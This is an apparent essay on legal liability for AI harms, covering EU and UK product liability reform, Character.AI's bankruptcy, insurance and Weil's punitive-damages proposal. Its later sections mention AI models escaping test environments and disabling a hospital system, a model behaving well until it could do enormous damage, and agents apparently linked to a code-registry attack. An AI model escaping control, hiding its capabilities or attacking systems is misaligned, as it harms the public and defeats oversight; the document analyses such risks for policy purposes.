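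The accountant would have a harder time under the federal age law. The employer only has to prove that it relied on a *reasonable factor other than age*, and it can win even if there was a fairer way to choose. Familiarity with recent accounting software might be such a factor, although older applicants are less likely to have it. An unexplained score would be harder to defend, because the employer would struggle to show that the score was reasonable without knowing what produced it.

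This leaves the employer with a proper incentive to test what it buys. But the incentive depends on somebody bringing cases, and the federal government has largely stopped doing so. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to stop using the theory as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado's original AI act.

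The statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the age discrimination law in 2005, so private claimants can still sue. States can also sue under their own laws. An applicant normally has to complain to the commission before going to court. If it closes her complaint, she gets permission to sue but loses a federal investigator who could have demanded the employer's data. She would then need a lawyer willing to pay experts to look for a pattern in records she has not yet seen.

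## Europe's strict liability for software and AI

European Union legislation now settles whether a chatbot is a product, a question an American claimant can spend years arguing over. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes companies strictly liable for injuries caused by their defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products that first reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026.

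The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), like any directive, sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. With a few exceptions, those laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than this directive. Its reasoning is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start. Judges can use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create duties themselves.

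### Products, defendants and damage

Under the recitals, software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, so the argument OpenAI has made in the US, that ChatGPT is a service, would probably fail. Information is not a product, however, so the contents of an e-book are not covered. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021, under the 1985 law, that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader injured her foot.

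A chatbot company could make the same argument if its chatbot recommended a wrong dose of medicine. The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed the advice, while the chatbot's software produced it. No court has ruled on this under the new directive.

Non-commercial open-source software is also outside the directive, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

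The injured person can then look for a defendant in this order:

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a software developer | Whenever its product is defective |
| Maker of a component, such as an AI model | The manufacturer built in the component or agreed to its use, and it made the product defective |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer or component maker is outside the EU |
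| Company that stores and ships the product | As above, and the EU has no importer or representative |
| Distributor, and some online platforms | Nobody above can be identified in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Liability is joint and several, and contracts cannot limit what the companies owe the victim. However, a small software firm can get the company that uses its component to agree not to seek reimbursement from the firm.

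Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property other than the product itself, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is data used even partly for work. Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from qualifying damage, such as wages lost during an illness.

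### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn after release. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes predictable misuse by children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

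A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A judge would consider a line under the text box saying that the chatbot makes mistakes as one of the circumstances, but it would not be a defence in itself. The company gets some protection from a rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so releasing a safer model in June does not prove that the March model was defective.

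Product liability traditionally focuses on the moment a product leaves the factory, and a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. But the European Union does not allow this defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update makes a chatbot flatter people more, its maker is responsible for the result.

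### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the EU directive's recitals, this can include new documents that the company has to compile from material it already holds. Judges must also protect trade secrets and confidential legal advice, so a company that runs its safety tests through lawyers, as Workday did with its bias tests, may try to keep the results secret in Europe too.

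The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

The second could make the AI Act useful to injured people, but this is limited for now because the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027.

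If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. In complex cases, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if these would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works to establish that proof is difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

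### Defences and deadlines

Besides disputing the claim itself, a company can defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A component maker can also show that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

The *development-risk defence* covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Countries may restrict this defence or keep existing laws that exclude it. According to the law firm Jones Day, Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Sweden's and Germany's drafts keep it, partly to keep insurance prices predictable.

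The claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

These dates also matter for chatbots already on sale, because the 1985 law still governs products released before December 9. A substantially modified product counts as new, and under the recitals an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot might qualify if it changes the product's purpose or risks in ways the original risk assessment did not foresee. Lawyers will probably argue about this for years. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new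 regimes will both apply for about a decade.

### Which countries are ready

At least three of the 27 member states have finished writing the directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, listed Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as under way and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

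The Dutch government sent a bill to parliament in February (Rijksoverheid, *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten*, 2026). In Ireland, the responsible department has indicated that it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

Claimants suffer when a country transposes the directive late, because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot create a disclosure procedure that national law rules out. The victim might instead sue the state for failing to transpose the directive on time, which is a much harder case.

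### A claim over months with a chatbot

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher in Cologne uses a companion chatbot that an American company launched in Germany in February 2027. The chatbot runs on another developer's general-purpose model. He tells the chatbot that his colleagues are spying on him, and for seven months it agrees. By October he has stopped working. A psychiatrist certifies that he has a delusional disorder, and he loses €30,000 in pay.

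The app counts as a product and the certified illness as damage, and his lost pay follows from that damage. He can sue the app company, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The app company will probably argue that the chatbot's words were information, so he would do well to focus on how the software behaved. It kept the supposed spying in memory, raised it again in later conversations and kept agreeing with him.

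Next he must prove a defect, which he probably could not do without disclosure. His messages show what the chatbot told him, but not how often it endorses other people's delusions, whether the company tested for this or what the company changed afterwards. The messages and the diagnosis should make his claim plausible enough for the court to order the company to hand over its tests, complaints and update records. The outcome then depends on how the company responds to the order.

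| Response to the order | Is the app defective? |
|---|---|
| The company refuses | The court presumes so |
| Its tests show that the chatbot often endorses delusions | He has direct evidence of a defect |
| Its records are too technical to settle the matter | The court presumes so if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely |
| Its records show a rare fault that met every reasonable expectation of safety | Probably not, and he loses |

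He still has to show that the defect caused his illness. The company will argue that he was becoming ill anyway, and it can ask the court for relevant medical records, because both sides can request disclosure. Courts may eventually treat delusions as a typical harm from an overly agreeable chatbot and presume the link, but the first claimants will have few earlier cases to rely on.

The rule for complex cases could decide this claim. Suppose the judge, after hearing the experts, thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot's behaviour caused the illness. According to the recitals, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and the claimant would lose in a court that applied that standard. If the judge accepts that full proof is excessively difficult, 60% should count as likely, and the court would presume causation unless the company rebutted it. An American jury could find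 for the claimant at 60% without any presumption. At 30% he would probably lose in both Europe and America, so the directive offers little to someone whose illness had a more probable cause.

The app company would find it hard to use the development risk defence after the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 over agreeable chatbots. It could not blame a later update for the defect, since it supplied the update. The model developer would have a better defence if the app company had asked it for a model that agreed with everything.

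Germany's act gives him an extra reason to sue both companies. It lets courts order disclosure from third parties, so the developer might have to produce test results even if he sued only the app company. But according to A&O Shearman, a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and only a defendant's refusal creates a presumption of defect.

### Do the presumptions reverse the burden of proof?

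Companies' lawyers say the app company in the teacher's case could have to prove its product safe before he has proved it dangerous. Jones Day warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof, and reports that Sweden reads them as a "de facto" reversal. Phrases such as "excessive difficulties" are undefined, so courts in different countries may apply them differently. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive".

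The European Union answers in the recitals that manufacturers have expert knowledge and better information than the people they injure. The teacher cannot test last spring's version of the app, because it existed only on the company's computers. The EU also states in the recitals that it aims to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so he must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

"Reversal" is therefore too strong a word for complex cases. The rule lowers the standard the claimant must meet, and the company loses only if it cannot then produce better evidence. The presumption after a failure to disclose is harsher, since it does not require a likely defect, but a company can avoid it by handing over the documents. The industry's complaint is stronger for medicines, where a regulator has already examined detailed safety evidence, than for companion chatbots, which no regulator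 approves before release.

The reply has a weak point too, because a company can hold the records without understanding the product. The UK Law Commission's terms of reference, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, include the observation that "AI is opaque even to experts or AI developers". A company might disclose everything and still be unable to explain why its chatbot encouraged one man's delusion. Someone has to bear the cost of that uncertainty, and there is a fair case for choosing the company, because it decided to sell the product, can run more tests and can spread the cost across its customers.

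At a hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German chambers of commerce said that weak safeguards for trade secrets could raise prices and harm Germany as a place to do business. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation wanted more disclosure, including before a lawsuit starts. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for that, because a company that expects a court order already has a reason to show its evidence early and deter a hopeless claim.

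Parliament then gave each side something. It extended disclosure to outsiders and created a procedure in which an independent expert can examine material such as source code or training data, with the opposing side's access limited to its lawyers. It rejected an explicit ban on speculative searches through a company's files.

### Why the rejected job applicant gets nothing

If the accountant had applied for her jobs in Munich through screening software released in 2027, the directive would treat the software as a product and its vendor as a manufacturer. She would be eligible to claim because she is a person rather than a company. Her claim would still fail because she has not suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers.

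The accountant's lost salary is *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The teacher can recover lost pay because he was ill, but the accountant was healthy and unemployed, so she cannot. In a similar example from Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, product liability covers an injury caused by AI driving a car but not a bad career tip from a language model.

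Because she has suffered no damage that the directive covers, she also cannot use its help with evidence. She can get disclosure only if she has a plausible claim to compensation under the directive. Even if disclosure proved that the tool marked down everyone over fifty, she would still have no such claim.

She might try to get around this if the rejections caused medically certified depression. But she would have to show that the software lacked the *safety* people expect, and a fair rejection can cause depression too. A court would probably be reluctant to treat every hiring tool as a health hazard.

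The exclusion has a principled basis, since strict liability for any financial loss could make a vendor liable to thousands of people for a single bad formula, including those who would never have got the job. EU lawmakers left such losses to other laws. Under EU equality law, once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard for an applicant to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, although a national court could hold the employer's silence against it.

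### The directive the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 alongside the new product rules, would have helped the accountant more. It covered fault-based claims for any harm that national law already allowed compensation for, including discrimination, and it applied to companies that used AI as well as those that built it.

The proposal would have given courts two main powers. They could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the claimant had already asked for it and been refused. They could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty led to the AI's output, if the claimant proved the breach.

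In the accountant's case, suppose the disclosed records showed that the vendor had never checked its training data for age bias, a check the AI Act will require. She would still have had to show that this failure probably affected her score and that the score led to her rejection, but not exactly how the training data produced her score of 31 out of 100. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, thought the proposal too weak because people would still have to prove fault.

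The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and links it to concern about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation.

Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, said that withdrawing it would create legal uncertainty and favour large technology companies. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted another committee's opinion, had called it premature and unnecessary, since the AI Act and the product rules were both new. Złotowski's objection is reasonable for physical injuries, because strict liability is more generous to claimants than anything in the withdrawn text. But the product rules do not cover discrimination, privacy or financial loss,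 and fault-based claims over those harms remain under national law. Micallef Grimaud expects such claims to require complex case-by-case analysis of who caused what.

### Britain's proposals

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where strict product liability is still based on a 1987 act. The law firm Hausfeld says claims under that act have become so difficult that people increasingly sue for negligence or breach of contract, the routes the act was meant to improve on. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, opened a consultation on replacing much of the act.

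The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products, however a company supplies them. The commission also asks whether AI models should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The proposals would also make the design features of social media and other online platforms products in their own right, so claimants could argue directly that endless scrolling is a defect.

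A judge would also get seven principles for identifying a defect, and a product that met any one of them would be defective. For example, a product would be defective if its maker could reasonably have reduced a risk without compromising the benefits, or if a warning played down the risk. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) doubts that such a list can work alongside the existing test, which considers all the circumstances, without undermining it.

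The most original proposal covers cases where a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove. The company could accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, or contest it and take on the burden of disproving it. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) describes the reduction as 50%, while Mondaq describes 50% as an adjustable starting point.

If the teacher lived in Leeds and had a claim worth £100,000, the company could accept the defect and owe about £50,000, assuming he proved causation. If it contested the defect and had a 70% chance of winning, its expected bill would be £30,000 plus legal costs. Companies with good safety evidence would therefore tend to contest the defect, while those with poor evidence would tend to accept it. That seems a sensible way to share the cost of uncertainty, though a badly injured person might object to losing half the damages because a product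 was hard to understand.

In other ways the teacher would be worse off than in Cologne. The Law Commission does not propose a presumption of causation, though it invites views on one. A psychiatric illness that involved no physical injury or risk of one would count only if it fell within the natural range of reactions for a person of ordinary fortitude. The company would point out that most users do not develop delusions. Parents would be better placed, because the commission proposes compensation for close relatives who meet certain conditions and discusses children who suffer psychiatric harm from chatbots.

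The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate. As proposed, the new law would cover injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination, so the accountant would have no product claim in Britain either.

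## When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

A claimant in Europe or America can prove her whole case and still collect very little if the company has no money. A company that could not pay for an accident in full also has less financial incentive to prevent one.

### The Hand formula

The usual account of how liability makes people careful comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the *Hand formula*, a company is careless if it skips a precaution for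 which

B < P × L

Suppose an AI developer tests its models in a way that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A secure test facility that removes the risk for $20 million a year is worth buying. If the facility only halved the risk, it would prevent $50 million in expected harm a year and still be worth buying. If it cut the risk by a tenth, it would prevent only $10 million a year, which is less than it costs.

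Like the restaurant owner in Shavell's sprinkler example, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution.

### Why a company with little money takes less care

Now suppose the developer owns only $75 million. After a $10 billion accident, the victims could recover only that $75 million, and the company would close. Without the facility, the company expects to pay at most 1% of $75 million, or $0.75 million a year, so it will not spend $20 million to avoid that.

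Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when its assets are too small to cover the damages a court orders it to pay. Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* set out the theory. Such a company treats every loss larger than its assets as if the loss equalled its assets.

| Company's assets | Most it expects to pay per year | Does it buy the $20 million facility? |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million | $0.75 million | No |
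| $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| $2 billion | $20 million | It makes no difference to the company |
| $5 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | Yes |

The company with $5 billion could pay only half the damages, but that is enough to make this precaution worthwhile for the company. It would still refuse a $60 million precaution that society should want it to buy.

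Shavell found that a lack of money weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence. Suppose the $20 million facility only halves the risk, and the developer has $3 billion. Under strict liability, the developer pays after any accident, even if it was careful. The facility would reduce its expected payments from $30 million to $15 million, so the developer would not buy it, because it would spend $20 million to save $15 million. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the facility would reduce expected payments from $30 million to zero, and the developer would buy it. This advantage of negligence depends on whether courts can tell that an AI developer was careful, which is hard when the industry has few customary precautions.

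These calculations leave out reputation, conscience and the profits a company would lose by closing. A young company with $75 million in the bank and good prospects might be worth far more than $75 million to its owners, so they would not want to risk losing it. Owners have less to lose if they already expect the company to fail.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

People who sue a company normally cannot recover money that has already gone to its shareholders. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Dupré. Press reports in 2024 said that Google's $2.7 billion licensing and hiring deal bought out those investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death that October, after the deal.

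The January 2026 settlements with Garcia and four other families were only "in principle", according to a court filing quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, and Pennsylvania sued it in May.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Mint reported that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Bankruptcy forms use broad bands like these, so the figures do not show the size of any shortfall.

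Lawsuits were only one reason for the failure. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* gives figures from the court papers. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries. In August, its best month of the year for revenue, it took in $5.3 million from subscriptions and advertising. That was about 44 cents per active user, while computing alone cost 58 cents per user. The company had already switched to cheaper open models and cut its monthly computing bill by almost half since late 2024, but was still losing $8–9 million a month.

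A company can survive losses like these if investors keep funding it, and at this point the lawsuits mattered more than the losses. Character.AI approached 28 possible partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable. Litigation and regulatory risk had scared off investors and buyers, according to court documents described in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). The company probably could not have lasted long on its August revenue, but without the lawsuits it might have found a buyer while it still had more to sell.

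### Disney's offer and the sale

Disney sent Character.AI a legal demand in September 2025 to remove chatbots based on Disney characters. A year later, Disney hired most of Character.AI's employees. It then offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, excluding the app and users' data. Other companies could also bid.

Disney offered far more for the staff than for the software. It hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Creditors get none of that money, because a company does not own its employees, and Disney could fairly say that the staff were free to work for anyone. This is a problem for people with claims against an AI company, because much of the company's value may lie in employees who can leave.

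A coalition of states objected that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). The states also argued that the hiring had put off other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court may consider those separately.

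On December 2 Character.AI announced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would get its licence for $20 million (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The $44.7 million cash total is about a sixtieth of what Google paid in 2024. The buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

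Neither sale is final. The judge had planned to consider both on December 7, but the objecting states and a consumer data watchdog have asked for a one-week delay, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

### What the families can recover

The five families have not yet received their settlements, which are not final, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*. The amounts are unknown. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company and sets the order in which its creditors are paid. Lenders whose loans are secured by its property come first, followed by the cost of the bankruptcy and certain debts such as wages and taxes. Injured people usually come after these and share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

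Suppose Character.AI receives the full sale price of $44.7 million, earlier claims take $14.7 million of it, and ordinary creditors are owed $90 million. Each ordinary creditor would get a third of what it was owed, so a family with a $3 million settlement would receive $1 million. Apart from the sale price, these numbers are invented. The family could receive more if the company has liability insurance, or less if it continues to lose money.

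The families cannot easily pursue the buyers, because someone who buys a company's assets does not usually take on its debts. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a sale is really a merger. A draft order for the Disney deal would leave Character.AI responsible for the lawsuits and declare that no merger has taken place.

They could try to recover some of the 2024 money. Bankruptcy law lets creditors undo certain payments a company made to its owners before it failed. The federal rule reaches back only two years, and Google's deal was slightly older, but many state laws allow four. Somebody would have to show that the deal left the company unable to pay its debts, or that its owners meant to keep the money from creditors.

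Google is a more likely source of compensation than Character.AI because Google can afford to pay, and a Character.AI bankruptcy does not end the claims against Google. The early ruling that let Garcia's claims against Google proceed may therefore have been worth more to her than anything the judge decided about Character.AI.

The bankruptcy is better evidence about compensation than about deterrence. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 despite its weak finances, and its bankruptcy does not show that it had earlier skipped precautions because it expected never to pay for the harm.

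### Meta could afford to settle

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and hidden the dangers. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) gives this figure and calls the deal the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) confirms the approximate total and says Meta will pay over ten years if the court approves.

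Meta is guaranteed to pay about $12.1 billion, according to *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). It will pay the rest only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar safety features and together pay a matching sum.

Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Spread evenly over ten years, the full settlement would cost it about three days' revenue a year, and the guaranteed part just over two. Meta will very probably still exist in 2036, so its ten-year promise is worth having, whereas the same promise from Character.AI would have been nearly worthless.

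Even a company that can pay for the harm it causes may not pay enough to make it careful. The states that sued Meta said they were seeking around $200 billion in penalties, while Meta said they wanted as much as $1.4 trillion, according to Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026). If the features the states complained about earned Meta more than the settlement costs it, the settlement gives other companies little reason to avoid those features. Florida rejected the settlement as insufficient and is continuing its own case.

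But a company that stays in business can also change its product. Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, block overnight use and let an independent auditor check its compliance. These terms may help children more than the money, and a company about to close could not have followed them for the ten years they last.

The payments go to the states, partly for programmes such as youth mental health services, and Meta accepts no liability. Someone injured like the young woman who won the Los Angeles verdict still has to bring their own case.

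### Compulsory insurance

A law could require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as most places require of drivers. Few judgment-proof companies would buy enough voluntarily. Full cover for the $10 billion risk would cost at least $100 million a year, the insurer's expected payout, but the company with $75 million has an expected loss of only $0.75 million without insurance.

If the law required the company to buy full insurance, it would have a reason to build the $20 million test facility, because an insurer that could see the facility working would reduce the premium by about $100 million. If the company could afford neither the facility nor the premium, it would have to stop the tests.

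The facility would be worth buying only if the law required almost $2 billion of cover. If the law required only $500 million, the facility would save the company about $5 million in premiums and $0.75 million in expected losses of its own, which is still far less than the facility costs.

The oil and gas industry provides good evidence that such rules can work. In a 2019 study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower examined what happened when Texas required producers to have insurance, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

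Insurers know a lot about oil wells but very little about AI models that escape their test environments. Shavell later found that compulsory insurance can even make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. The company's $75 million would no longer be at risk, and its premium would not depend on how careful it was.

Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them. These clauses affect deployers as well as developers. An employer with an ordinary business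 policy might no longer be covered for a claim over what its chatbot said.

Insurers can absorb one very large claim more easily than thousands of related claims at once. One car's brake failure doesn't affect other drivers' brakes, but a fault in a widely used model could injure people through many products on the same day. Premiums from careful customers cannot cover the losses of careless ones if they all claim at once.

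Anthropic has told investors that insurance cover has limits. Most companies give investors this warning, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's own insurance, but it fits insurers' behaviour. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought that figure was much too high. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of a $10 billion accident.

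The American nuclear industry pools its risk to cover accidents too large for private insurance alone. Each reactor's owner buys as much insurance as the market will provide, and after a large accident all the owners contribute to a common fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. AI developers could pool their risks too, which would give each of them a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in return, so victims would depend on the government to cover any damage above the cap. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and careful developers would object to paying for accidents caused by careless ones.

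### Making parent companies and shareholders pay

A large company can put dangerous work in a small subsidiary. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, and this protects parent companies as well as individual investors. Courts sometimes ignore the separation between the two companies, usually when the parent has abused it, for example by treating the subsidiary's money as its own.

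If the developer with $75 million belonged to a parent with $50 billion, and the parent were fully liable, the group would expect to pay $100 million a year for the risky tests, so it would buy the facility.

The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested this effect in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, a 2021 study of industrial pollution. After a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. If chemical companies respond to liability this way, AI companies probably would too.

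The usual objection is that people would invest less if they could lose more than they put in. Investors would have to watch companies they know little about, and a new developer would find it harder to raise money. Limiting the rule to parent companies that control their subsidiaries avoids most of this problem, since a controlling parent can give orders and inspect the results, while a pension fund with a 0.1% stake cannot.

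A more serious difficulty is that a company can obtain another's staff and technology without becoming its parent. Google got Character.AI's founders and technology through a hiring deal and a licence, and Disney is taking the same approach. A rule that held parent companies liable would not have covered either of them. Stricter rules for parents would make such deals more attractive, so courts would also have to consider who contributed to a product and what they knew. Garcia asked the court to do this in her claims against Google.

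Parent liability also stops working when the harm costs more than the parent can pay. Very few companies could pay $100 billion, and none could pay for the worst accidents people fear from frontier AI.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for such accidents before they happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident came with a risk of harm too large for anyone to insure or pay for. Punitive damages are a sum added to the ordinary damages that compensate a claimant for harm. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require proof of malice in these cases.

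Suppose the escaped model that knocked out the hospital's booking system caused $10 million in injuries to patients. If a jury decides that this kind of escape also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the developer pays the $10 million plus another $100 million (one-thousandth of $100 billion).

This might be the right amount because 1,000 such escapes would do about $10 billion of ordinary harm and, on average, lead to one $100 billion catastrophe. If developers paid $110 million for each escape, they would pay $110 billion in total, which equals the total harm, and no court would have to collect $100 billion from a ruined company. If a developer could itself pay $20 billion after a catastrophe, only the remaining $80 billion would count toward the extra sum, which would fall to $80 million.

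The weak point is the 1-in-1,000 estimate. If the jury chose 1 in 100 instead, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion, and if it chose 1 in 100,000, an extra $1 million. Experts on AI risk disagree by at least that much, and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case. Weil's supporters can answer that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely wrong for some accidents. That is a good reason to charge developers something for the risk, but it is less clear that a jury in one case should set the amount, when a regulator could publish estimates and apply them to every company.

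American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the hospital award is exactly ten times. The Court has sometimes taken account of harm that nearly happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a $100 billion catastrophe would be outside the hospital case.

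The proposal also works only if small accidents happen first and have the same causes as large ones. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident for which a court could make its developer pay. A developer facing an extra $100 million per escape would have a strong reason to hide any escapes that nobody outside had noticed, so Weil's damages would work much better if developers also had to report incidents.

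They would not solve the judgment-proof problem on their own. The developer with $75 million could not pay the $110 million award either. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. If no insurer would sell enough, the requirement would amount to a ban. A legislature that wants to ban a dangerous kind of test would do better to ban it by statute, because an insurer, unlike most regulators, does not have to explain its refusals.

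## Liability for harm caused by frontier AI

Even a rich, fully insured developer owes nothing until a court finds it liable. The patients in the hospital case never used the developer's product or agreed to its terms, so they have to rely on law that protects strangers. People who fear a catastrophe have a harder problem, because they want a court to act before anyone is hurt.

### What developers' agents did in 2026

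In May 2026 RubyGems, a registry where programmers download shared code, paused new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of code packages. Independent researchers later connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, and the company says it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

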